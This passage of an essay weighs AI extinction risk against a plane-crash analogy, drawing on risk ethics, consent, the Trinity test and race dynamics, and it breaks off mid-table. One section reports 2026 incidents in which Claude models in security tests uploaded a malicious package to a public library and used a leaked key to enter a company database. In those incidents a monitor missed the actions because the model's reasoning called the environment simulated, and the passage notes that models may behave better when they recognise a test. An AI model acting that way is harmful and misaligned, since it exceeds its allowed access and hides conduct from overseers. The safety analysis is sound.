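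NASA has since become stricter. Its limit for the first two Artemis moon landings is a 1-in-30 chance of losing the crew, and *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* gives 1 in 200 as the comparable figure for a 210-day mission to the International Space Station. So even professional astronauts no longer have to accept a 10 percent risk, as one would expect with better spacecraft.

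The astronauts on early Space Shuttle flights may have faced a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, but they are a poor example of people accepting such a risk because nobody had asked them to. According to collectSPACE, a NASA study later calculated that each of the first nine flights had a 1-in-9 chance of a catastrophic accident, and that each of the next 16, which ended with the loss of Challenger in 1986, had a 1-in-10 chance. At the time, managers believed the risk was 1 in 100,000 and engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100.

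The hindsight figures may also be too high. At those odds, the chance of 24 safe returns before Challenger was only about 7 percent, so either the crews were lucky or the figures overstate the risk. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), a later version of the analysis, puts the risk of the first flight a little lower, at 1 in 12, which is still several times what the engineers believed.

Underestimates like this are common with new machines because engineers can add up only the failures they have thought of. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) calculates that just before Challenger's last flight the true risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have shown. The paper found a similar gap in nuclear power, where the first full study had predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years,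 but three accidents had melted a core in about 15,000 reactor-years, a rate of one per 5,000.

Passengers on a first flight therefore have reason to treat the engineers' 10 percent as a low estimate. Superintelligence would be a first flight too, which strengthens the case for refusing. But it would be a mistake to multiply AI researchers' estimates by five. The Shuttle and reactor analyses missed unknown failures because they added up the failures of known parts. Somebody who gives a 10 percent chance of extinction from AI is making an overall guess that may already allow for surprises.

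These cases don't change the original judgement that people going on holiday are right to refuse a flight with a 10 percent risk of death. But refugees, patients and astronauts can all reasonably accept that risk, so premise 2 doesn't establish that it is always unacceptable. Anyone who uses the plane analogy to argue against AI has to show that humanity's situation is more like the holidaymaker's than the patient's.

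### What the formula leaves out

Counting value in years of life overstates people's willingness to gamble. Suppose a drug either kills you or extends your remaining life from 40 years to 80. If every year is worth the same, taking it is worthwhile at any risk of death below 50 percent. Many people would refuse at 40 percent, and they needn't be making a mistake, since they may care less about distant years or have young children who need them now. The formula can account for this by valuing the longer life at less than twice the shorter one, but the acceptable risk then depends on a value judgement that can't be made from safety records.

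The analogy also describes one person's bet. The same plane could carry the dying patient, whose break-even risk is 95 percent, and the holidaymaker, whose break-even risk is 0.05 percent. This causes no trouble when each can decide separately whether to board. If they had to fly or stay together, then at any crash risk between those two figures the patient would want to fly and the holidaymaker would want to stay. Averaging their break-even risks would hide that disagreement.

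The formula also ignores rights. An airline might know that one of its planes has a 1-in-3,000 chance of crashing and sell tickets without telling anyone. The holidaymaker's break-even risk is 1 in 2,081, so by the formula they are still better off on board. But they would rightly be furious to find out, because the airline made a decision about their life that they had the right to make themselves.

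## A crash that kills everyone and cannot be learned from

For a single passenger, a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing is as dangerous as an AI with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. But people who weren't on the plane can investigate the crash, whereas an AI catastrophe may leave no one alive to find out what went wrong.

Suppose each of the world's eight billion people boards a separate small plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing. About 800 million people die and 7.2 billion land safely. Now suppose they all board one enormous plane with the same risk. The expected number of deaths is still 800 million, but there is a 10 percent chance that nobody survives. Whether the second arrangement is worse depends on whether extinction is bad for any reason besides the deaths it involves.

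### 99 percent and 100 percent

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100 percent. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

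Parfit thought the difference between a war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent, because the survivors could rebuild. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history lasted a day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second. Parfit would be wrong if only deaths mattered, since the first 99 percent contains 99 times as many people as the last 1 percent. He expected agreement from people who care about the total sum of happiness, and from people who care most about science, art and progress towards a just world, since the greatest achievements would probably come later.

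In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct, so nothing bad would happen if humanity disappeared because everybody freely decided not to have children. On *further-loss views*, such as Parfit's, the absence of people afterwards is an additional loss, and often a much larger one. Torres also describes a third group, who think a world without people would be better, but almost all of them oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

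Someone with an equivalence view can regard the eight billion small planes and the one enormous plane as equally bad in expectation. But they may find the enormous plane somewhat worse because, as Torres points out, people who know that everyone is about to die may suffer a despair that ordinary disasters don't cause. On a further-loss view, the enormous plane is far worse. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that 10^16 people could still live on Earth. A 10 percent chance of losing all of them is an expected loss of 10^15 lives, more than a million times the 800 million expected deaths among people alive today.

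The argument against building superintelligence therefore holds on both kinds of view. Torres, who holds an equivalence view, doubts that AI will kill everyone but still wants to prevent catastrophes that could. An expected 800 million deaths is roughly ten times the toll of the Second World War, and people can find that appalling without caring about future generations. Häggström has come to see future generations as an "impractical detour" in this debate, since an AI that kills everyone by 2030 would kill his readers and their families.

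But scale alone doesn't lower the break-even risk, because everyone alive might also gain if superintelligence went well. Multiplying both V0 and V1 by eight billion leaves that risk unchanged. On a further-loss view, the break-even risk can be much lower, because a catastrophe would also destroy the long future humanity might have had without superintelligence. People who think humanity needs superintelligence to have that future will disagree.

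Two possibilities complicate the comparison between these views. One is that the AI outlasts humanity. Torres notes that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", so a superintelligence that killed every human being might count as humanity's continuation. Someone who accepts that definition and thinks the AI's existence would be valuable may see a smaller further loss, though the eight billion deaths would be just as bad. The other possibility is that people survive but are permanently disempowered. An equivalence view gives little reason to object to this if their lives are pleasant, while on a further-loss view it could be nearly as bad as extinction.

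### What most people think about extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public a version of Parfit's question in which the catastrophe kills 80 percent of people instead of 99. Participants first ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Among British participants who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, only 23 percent thought the step from 80 to 100 percent was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80 percent. In an American sample, 19 percent did.

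These judgements changed easily. When the researchers reminded other British participants that survivors could have a long future, the share rose to 50 percent. When they described that future as better than today in every conceivable way, it rose to 77 percent. The second description strongly suggests the answer, but the first adds only Parfit's point. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the victims and neglect what comes later. A plane-crash story encourages the same habit, since all its losses are on board. For anyone who accepts a further-loss view after reflection, the analogy makes AI risk seem less serious than it is.

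More recent surveys suggest that people who fear extinction don't necessarily make preventing it a priority. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 percent of one American sample thought extinction in the next 100 years would be bad, while 25 percent thought it would be neither good nor bad. When asked about extinction on its own, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind law and order and ahead of transportation.

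The median American in the first sample put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, and said it would have to reach 30 percent for preventing extinction to become the top priority. Most of these people would presumably refuse a flight with a 5 percent chance of crashing. The two views can be consistent, because refusing a flight means one person misses a trip, while making extinction the top priority takes money and attention from hospitals and schools. Still, their answers are a reason not to assume that people will be as horrified by a risk to humanity as by the same risk on a plane.

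### How flying became safe

Aviation has become safer partly because people were still alive to study past crashes. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped flying its Comets while engineers corrected everything they thought might have caused the accident. Flights resumed in March, and about two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

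British investigators then put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside, simulating thousands of flights, until the cabin split. The cause was metal fatigue, in which tiny cracks grow each time a part comes under strain. De Havilland redesigned the plane, and other manufacturers learned from its mistake.

The same thing happened with software more than 60 years later. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after an automatic system responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Regulators let other 737 MAXs keep flying, and in March 2019 a second one crashed in Ethiopia after a similar failure, killing 157. Regulators then grounded the plane for about 20 months while Boeing changed the system. With both aircraft, a crash and an investigation did not prevent the next crash.

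Over the long run, learning of this kind has helped make flying much safer. MIT researchers found one death per 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk per boarding fell by a factor of about 39 in half a century, through better engines, navigation and training as well as lessons from accidents.

### Planes first, safety later

Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg said in a 2016 interview that worries about AI reminded him of somebody in the 1800s worrying that planes might one day crash. He said that people built planes first and dealt with safety afterwards, and that nobody would ever have built a plane if safety had come first.

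Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar comparison in an interview reported by Fortune (2023). He said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented turbojets yet, and engineers later made them extremely reliable. LeCun expected AI to become safe through the same "iterative refinement". In a statement quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he granted that getting AI slightly wrong might hurt some people, as cars and planes have, but said it "will not wipe out humanity".

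LeCun is right that engineers can't fix the details of a machine that doesn't exist. Zuckerberg's history is less accurate, because the Wright brothers worked on safety while they built the plane. They tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel and spent years learning to control gliders before they added an engine, partly because an earlier pioneer, Otto Lilienthal, had died in a glider crash.

The main reply to both men is that "build first, fix later" works only if somebody survives to do the fixing. If the first Comet crash had killed everyone on Earth, nobody would have been left to run the water-tank tests that helped find the fault. LeCun's opponents dispute his claim that mistakes with AI won't wipe out humanity. The history of jets can't settle that dispute, because a badly designed turbojet could kill everyone on a plane but not everyone on Earth.

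The choice of examples also biases the comparison. Jets, trains and printing presses are popular examples because they turned out well. Choosing examples that way makes past worries look excessive, because it leaves out the warnings that proved correct. People who thought hydrogen airships were too dangerous for passengers were right, and the *Hindenburg* fire of 1937 helped to end that form of travel. Asbestos and leaded petrol also deserved more suspicion than they got.

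This objection doesn't show that AI is dangerous. A list containing only airships, asbestos and leaded petrol would be just as biased, and an optimist could point out that society survived those technologies and eventually restricted them. But no such list could include a technology that had killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write it. The record is therefore good evidence that societies can recover from local disasters, but weak evidence about whether a global one is possible.

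### Whether smaller failures give enough warning

A better answer for the optimists is that AI arrives in many versions, so nobody will go straight from a harmless chatbot to a superintelligence. On this view, early versions will fail in ways that hurt some people, and developers will correct the faults before building anything powerful enough to kill everyone. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun said it would be stupid to build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it without testing it and hope it didn't blow up. He said it took decades of careful engineering to make airliners as safe as they are. TIME added an editor's note about the harm caused by that trial and error.

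The events of 2026 are a fair test of this answer. Anthropic (2026) examined four incidents in which its Claude models got into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of text on a target computer. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked a password or key that the model used to enter a security company's database.

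In some ways, this is how learning from small failures should work. Nobody died, Anthropic published what happened, and it arranged for an outside group, METR, to investigate. It also built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent. Anthropic calls the incidents "valuable warning shots".

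But the learning was slow and incomplete. The earliest of the four incidents took place in January 2026, but Anthropic's first search missed it, and the company found it only in August. In July the company described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. It found no single root cause. Anthropic had no warning of misconduct this serious from its pre-release tests, although it had seen milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models.

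One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would also have missed the worst incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. This makes AI incidents harder to investigate than plane crashes, because a model's explanation of its actions can mislead investigators.

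The simulation has a similar weakness, because a model may behave differently if it notices that it is in a test. The Comet test reproduced the real fault because metal cracks in a water tank much as it does in the air. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake, so Anthropic can't be sure how they would behave in a real system. Anthropic also warns that future models may recognize tests and behave better during them, in which case a good result could make a dangerous model look safe.

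Developers must also be willing to apply what they learn. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 with extra exercises that taught it to accept failure instead of breaking rules. It released a version without those exercises because staff found the released version more usable and safety tests showed only a small difference between the two. The company now considers that decision a mistake.

The optimists' answer works only if enough small failures come before a fatal one. Suppose developers need to learn from ten failures before AI is safe, and one failure in 100 kills everyone. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.99^10, or about 90 percent, which is roughly the passenger's odds. If one failure in ten kills everyone, the chance falls to about 35 percent. These numbers are invented, and each new release adds a risk of its own, but the example shows that the total risk can be large even if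 developers get a long series of useful small failures.

I think the 2026 incidents support the optimists on one important point, that serious misbehaviour can show up while it is still survivable. They don't show that we will learn fast enough, or that a fix for today's models will work on a superintelligence.

### The Trinity test

The first nuclear explosion is a closer precedent for risking everyone at once. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, set it off in New Mexico in July 1945 in the Trinity test. Some of its physicists had wondered whether the heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and whether this could release enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who later gave three in a million as the highest chance of this he would accept, recalled taking the possibility very seriously. Inside Science's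 *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as saying it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the chance of ending mankind.

The physicists could address the question by calculation. A burning region of air gains energy from fusion and loses it as radiation, so the fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the two in a report of August 1946. Where they were unsure, they deliberately made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered, although the ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at around 100 billion degrees, far hotter than any bomb then planned could make the air.

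The report nevertheless ends by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Häggström compares this with OpenAI's 2023 report on its model GPT-4. That report said GPT-4 probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and OpenAI released the model although the report also said the risks needed more research.

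The physicists wrote their report 13 months after the Trinity test, although Häggström's account suggests that they tested the bomb despite the doubts in it. On Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein says it is unclear whether the report's reasoning matches what the physicists relied on before the test, though it was probably similar. He also finds it hard to say how seriously they took the danger. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world or only New Mexico. But James Conant, a senior leader of the project, was so stunned by the length of the flash that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

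Wellerstein describes a 1979 study that ruled out a spreading nuclear explosion in the Earth's air or oceans under any circumstances. Igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain. An optimist about AI can fairly cite this as a case in which a feared catastrophe turned out to be impossible.

The good result doesn't by itself show that the physicists had been careful enough. If the atmosphere had ignited, nobody would have been left to criticize them, so anyone looking back would always find that the gamble had turned out well. Nuclear physicists could also make large mistakes. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released about two and a half times the expected energy because its designers had overlooked an important reaction in the fuel. The fallout poisoned people on inhabited islands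 and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists could find and correct that error because almost everyone survived it.

Trinity resembles the development of superintelligence in that a small group decided for everyone without asking them, and couldn't rehearse the worst outcome. But the physicists could calculate a margin of safety from well-tested laws, and their calculations suggested there was no danger. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave, and many of them put the risk at 10 percent or more. That is over 30,000 times the limit Compton gave for stopping the bomb test.

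## People who never agreed to the risk

The physicists at Trinity took a chance, if only a tiny one, with the lives of people who had never heard of the bomb. The airplane analogy leaves such people out, because its passenger hears the odds and can decide not to board. People today can refuse to use AI or work for an AI company, but they will still die if a superintelligence kills everyone.

A passenger deciding whether to board wants to know whether the risk is wise for them, while the question about AI is whether some people may take the risk for everyone. An *imposed risk* is one that some people create for others who have not agreed to it. Even if a risk is worth taking for everybody, it doesn't follow that a few people may impose it.

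The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that someone who only maximizes expected value sees no moral difference between taking a risk for some gain and exposing another person to the same risk for the same gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of having to choose between exposing one person to a 90 percent chance of death and exposing each of 100 people to a 1 percent chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so someone following this rule would expose the one person to the 90 percent risk, which many people would find unfair.

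*Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) lists several things that can make an imposed risk worse. The possible harm may be great, the people at risk may not have consented, and someone else may make the decision or collect the benefit. AI developers raise most of these concerns, whereas an old hermit without family or friends who swims for pleasure, despite the danger of drowning, raises almost none. It is harder to judge who benefits from AI, because a good outcome could help everyone, although the companies' owners are already getting rich. The developers are also on the plane themselves, which is some evidence that they believe it is safe, but people can be reckless with their own lives as well as other people's, as drunk drivers are.

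### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström begins with a taxi driver who asks permission to take a risk. You are in the back of the taxi with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The annoyed driver asks whether to try jumping the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so you say no.

This decision is even easier than the one about the plane. For someone with 40 years left to live, saving five minutes justifies a risk of death of about one in 4.2 million. The jump is about 42,000 times riskier.

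Häggström wrote this in August 2025, and compared the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release the model GPT-5. Both want to do something useful, and in both cases the possible loss is many times larger than the gain they hope for. But Häggström names three differences:

- The taxi passengers know the probability of a crash, while nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model.
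- The stakes are vastly greater with AI. GPT-5 might do far more good than five saved minutes, but eight billion people might die instead of four.
- The driver asks the passengers, while Altman has asked few or none of the people whose lives may be at risk.

Häggström argues that all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

The point about permission is the most convincing. A driver who jumps the car without asking the passengers wrongs them even if it lands safely, and so would a developer who took a serious risk with everyone's life, even if no harm resulted.

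The other two differences need more argument. An unknown risk could be below 1 percent or above it. Not knowing the risk is a reason for restraint if waiting would bring better evidence, or if underestimating the danger would do much more harm than overestimating it. Both conditions are plausible for AI, but neither follows just from not knowing the risk. Larger stakes justify more restraint only if the possible loss grows more than the possible benefit. That is easy to believe about one new chatbot, but people who expect superintelligence to cure most diseases won't accept it for superintelligence.

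### Why everybody can't have a veto

The taxi case suggests that developers should ask people for their consent. Doctors already have to do this under the rule of informed consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that this rule lets a single patient with no medical training veto what the experts propose.

It's hard to extend that veto to a whole society. People have a right not to be killed, so it seems they should also have a right not to be put at risk of being killed. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm can be and still violate somebody's rights. If every probability counts, you may not drive through a town until everyone who lives there has agreed. Your neighbours would need your permission to drive too, and everyone would end up blocking everyone else, a result the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "a society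 of stalemates".

One solution is to set a threshold, so that nobody needs consent to impose a risk on others below, say, one in a million. Nozick found this hard to justify. People who believe in rights usually think that stealing even a penny violates them. If a harm that is sure to happen can violate rights however small it is, it isn't clear why a risk of harm should have to reach a minimum probability to violate them.

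Another option, majority voting, would still expose the people who voted no to the risk. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, thinks this shouldn't be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Giving every person a veto would block nearly every large project, including most of those that made the modern world rich, but anything less exposes some people to risks they never accepted.

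Hansson has two further objections to using informed consent outside medicine. One is that nobody can say exactly who belongs to the affected group. With AI, the group is unusually easy to identify because it includes everyone, although young children and future generations can't give or refuse consent. The other is that informed consent lets people only accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should also help work out the alternatives.

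This second objection also applies to the plane story, in which the passenger can only accept or refuse a seat on a plane that others have already built. The public could have a say in AI much earlier, for example over which systems companies may build and what tests those systems must pass.

Häggström accepts that informed consent doesn't fit decisions on this scale, but still thinks AI companies need collective consent through democracy. Even if nobody dies, the companies' plans would probably disrupt every part of the job market and transform society, so people have a right to be consulted. Häggström says such consent would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understand the subject, and he saw neither in 2025.

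Elections would help but not fully solve the problem. A vote in the United States would leave out about 96 percent of humanity, and developers in other countries might ignore the result. There are also limits to what a majority can authorize. If 51 percent of a town voted to put all its residents on a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing, the other 49 percent would have good reason to object.

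### Starr's factor of one thousand

People seem to tolerate more danger when they choose it themselves. The best-known attempt to measure the difference is the engineer Chauncey Starr's 1969 paper, *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*. He assumed that society finds an acceptable balance between risks and benefits by trial and error, so accident records show which risks people accept. He estimated the dollar benefit of various activities and compared it with the number of deaths they caused.

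*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) quotes the result that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones. The acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so an activity that was twice as valuable could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable. If the factor of 1,000 were right, a holidaymaker who would choose to run a risk of 1 in 2,081 would tolerate a risk of only about 1 in 2 million if somebody else imposed it.

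The factor is poorly supported. Otway and Cohen reanalysed Starr's data and found that the line for involuntary risks rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so the position of that point was arbitrary. Without that point, acceptable involuntary risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit, and acceptable voluntary risk with the power of 1.8. The two lines cross, and the ratio between them changes with the benefit, so no single factor can describe it.

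The estimates of benefit were uncertain too. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per American per year, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gives about $100. They called any numerical ratio between voluntary and involuntary risks speculative, though they agreed that personal control and the chance to avoid a danger seem important to people.

Accident records also show only what people put up with. A family living next to a coal plant may have stayed because they couldn't afford to move, or because nobody told them about the smoke, so their staying doesn't mean they agreed to the risk.

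Commercial flying is on the involuntary list. Passengers choose their flight, but they can't inspect the engines, so airlines and regulators decide how much risk they face. Real passengers are therefore less free than the one in the thought experiment and depend on strict safety rules for protection. People who want similar rules for AI can point to this dependence without claiming that the public is in exactly the same position as passengers.

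### When imposing a risk can be fair

Nearly everything we do puts others at some risk, so a theory of imposed risk has to explain which risks are acceptable. One approach is the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, under which an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. The theory compares one person's objection with another's instead of adding up everyone's gains and losses.

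Contractualists disagree about when to judge those objections. On the *ex post* view, we judge the objection of the person who is eventually harmed. A worker who dies building a bridge has a much stronger objection than any commuter who would have had to take a longer route, so this view could forbid bridges and air travel. On the *ex ante* view, we judge each person's prospects before anybody knows who will be harmed. Suppose a vaccine kills one child in a million but protects every child from a disease that would kill one in 1,000. Each child's prospects are better with the vaccine, so nobody can reasonably object to it.

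The ex ante view doesn't lead to a simple answer about AI. A healthy ten-year-old with 70 years ahead would lose seven years of expected life from a 10 percent risk of extinction, which is grounds for a strong objection unless safe AI would bring the child something worth more. A patient who will die in two years without a cure might live another 40 with one. If AI would find the cure in time, going ahead at the same risk would raise the patient's expected remaining life from two years to 36. Refusing would therefore lose the patient 34 expected years, so the patient's objection to refusing looks much stronger than the child's objection to going ahead.

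A contractualist could reply that the child would die because of something other people built, while the patient would die of a disease that nobody imposed. Many philosophers think we have a stronger duty not to kill than to rescue. There may also be a way to find the cure without endangering the child, in which case the patient's objection to refusing is much weaker.

Hansson, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, proposes instead that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that other considerations can override this right. On his view, the exposure is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, I may drive near your house because you may drive near mine, and we both benefit from cars.

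Building superintelligence doesn't fit this pattern well. A farmer in Malawi imposes no comparable risk on OpenAI's staff. Developers could still argue that the farmer will gain from AI, but then they need to show how the benefits will reach Malawi and that those benefits outweigh the danger.

Compensation is often part of the justification for everyday risks, too. Drivers carry insurance so that the people they injure are compensated. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism has trouble explaining why victims deserve this money, since each of them had a fair prospect beforehand. Extinction poses a more basic problem, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Companies can compensate people for scams and hacks, but not for extinction, the crash in the plane analogy.

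### Ordinary imposed risks and the losses from refusing

Defenders of AI development can point out that societies have always imposed risks without asking each person. Cars endanger pedestrians, and power plants pollute the air of people who never voted for them. The oral polio vaccine contained a weakened live virus that could spread from a vaccinated child to other people. It usually protected them, but in rare cases it paralysed them. The United States used this vaccine for decades before switching completely in 2000 to an injected vaccine without live virus.

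On the whole, people have benefited from technologies that also put them at risk. Econlib notes that people in rich, technologically advanced countries are on average far healthier and live far longer than people in poor ones. Few people in rich countries would give up electricity and modern medicine to avoid all the risks that came with them.

These examples show that imposing a risk without everybody's consent can be reasonable, but not that imposing a 10 percent risk is. At the US death rate for cars and other light vehicles, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would take about 1,500 years to reach a 10 percent chance of dying in a crash. If the risk from AI were one in a million, the comparison with traffic and vaccines would be much more persuasive.

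A better argument for going ahead with AI is that refusing also imposes losses on people who never agreed to them. Suppose AI would bring a cancer cure ten years sooner. The patients who die during those ten years never agreed to the delay, and some would gladly have accepted the risk. Since no available policy has everyone's consent, people who object to AI only because nobody asked them must explain why their lack of consent matters more than the patients'.

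Knutsson compares two reasons for driving faster than usual, which slightly increases the danger to pedestrians. It seems right to do this to get a badly injured person to the hospital, because the patient would otherwise suffer chronic pain. But it would be wrong to do it only to make somebody's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls a benefit that doesn't reduce anything bad a "pure benefit", and thinks risking great harm to others for a pure benefit is especially hard to justify.

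Medical cures are clearly like the drive to the hospital. Some of AI's other promised benefits, such as more enjoyable entertainment, are closer to the drive for pleasure. But Knutsson approves of driving fast to the hospital only because it adds only slightly to pedestrians' risk. If it had a 10 percent chance of killing every pedestrian in the city, the driver would have to slow down, even if the patient badly needed a doctor.

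### What the public says

Opinion polls are a poor substitute for the informed democratic decision that Häggström wants, but they give some idea of how such a decision might go. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent supported fast development without regulation.

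In January 2025, YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, another campaign group. Sixty percent favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans, and 87 percent favoured a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before releasing them.

Campaigners paid for both polls, and the wording probably helped them. It's easy to agree that AI should be proven safe when the question leaves out what people could lose by waiting, just as it's easy to refuse a flight when nobody mentions the destination. Neither result shows whether people would accept a 5 percent risk of extinction in return for a cure for cancer. But wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 64 to 5.

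Opposition may also have little effect at elections. The Americans surveyed by Coleman and colleagues ranked extinction low, and voters with similar priorities might tell a pollster that they want superintelligence stopped but choose a candidate because of crime or hospital waiting times. Companies could continue for years against the wishes of most people with few political consequences.

### Altman's "bad things"

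A public dispute over who may accept a risk for everyone began in early October 2026, when Sam Altman said on Politico's podcast Decoded that OpenAI thinks the world should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for people having agency. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) presented the remark as a reply to Anthropic's call for slower AI development.

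Cybernews' *Planes crashing, Teslas killing pedestrians* recounts how quickly critics responded. Senator Bernie Sanders asked which bad things Altman had in mind, and suggested several, including the loss of tens of millions of jobs, mass surveillance and "mass extinction". The privacy company Proton wrote that Altman is happy to accept bad things "as long as they happen to you". Illinois governor JB Pritzker said Altman shouldn't be deciding which bad things humanity has to accept.

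Sanders's mention of extinction was unfair to Altman. According to The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*, Altman was talking about hacks, scams and misuse, and thought people would do "orders of magnitude more" good than bad with AI. He also said he would not accept "really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control to AI. So he wasn't asking anyone to board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing. His argument is closer to the one for cars, which kill some people but are useful to many more.

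Pritzker's objection still applies. Altman adds up the benefits and harms across everyone, but a person who loses their savings to an AI scam may not be among those who benefit. Someone other than the seller should decide whether that tradeoff is fair and whether the victim is compensated.

Altman's exception for catastrophes also leaves open the most important question, which is how likely a catastrophe must be before the exception applies. No developer can reduce the probability of losing control to zero, so refusing "really catastrophic risk" has to mean refusing it above some level. That level could be Russell's one in 100 million or something close to the 10 percent in the plane story.

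Aronoff (2026) argues in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* that the whole discussion suits the industry, because people who are debating technology executives' opinions and character aren't talking about regulating their companies. Around the time of the podcast, Donald Trump met the heads of several AI companies at the White House, and the meeting produced a voluntary agreement for the companies to police themselves. If Aronoff is right, even an exact risk figure from Altman would not be enough, because lawmakers would still have to decide whether the public should accept that risk.

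## Whether anyone can refuse for humanity

A passenger who refuses to board the plane is safe whether or not it takes off, but a company or country that refuses to build a dangerous AI is safe only if everyone else refuses too. Lawmakers in one country could forbid its companies to build superintelligence, and its citizens might still die because a company in another country built it.

### One refusal and everyone's refusal

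Suppose that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of extinction, no matter who builds it, and that humanity faces this risk only once, when the first superintelligence appears. One developer is deciding whether to build it and believes there is a 90 percent chance that a rival will build it anyway.

If the developer goes ahead, the total risk is 10 percent. If it refuses, the risk is 0.9 × 10 percent, or 9 percent. If everyone refuses, the risk is zero.

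A developer that refuses alone therefore gives up the profits and influence but removes only a tenth of the danger, lowering the risk from 10 to 9 percent. Across eight billion people, that prevents an expected 80 million deaths. But the developer's own chance of survival rises only from 90 to 91 percent, so a company or government that thinks mainly of itself may decide that refusing is pointless. If its rival reasons the same way, both will build, although both would have been safer if neither had.

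How hard it is to avoid this depends on how much each developer wants to be first. Suppose two developers are equally capable, and each percentage point of extinction risk counts as a loss of one point. The risk is 10 percent whether one or both build. If both build, each has an even chance of winning the prize for being first.

| Prize for being first | If the rival refuses | If the rival builds | Likely result |
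|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | Building: −6. Refusing: 0 | Building: −8. Refusing: −10 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
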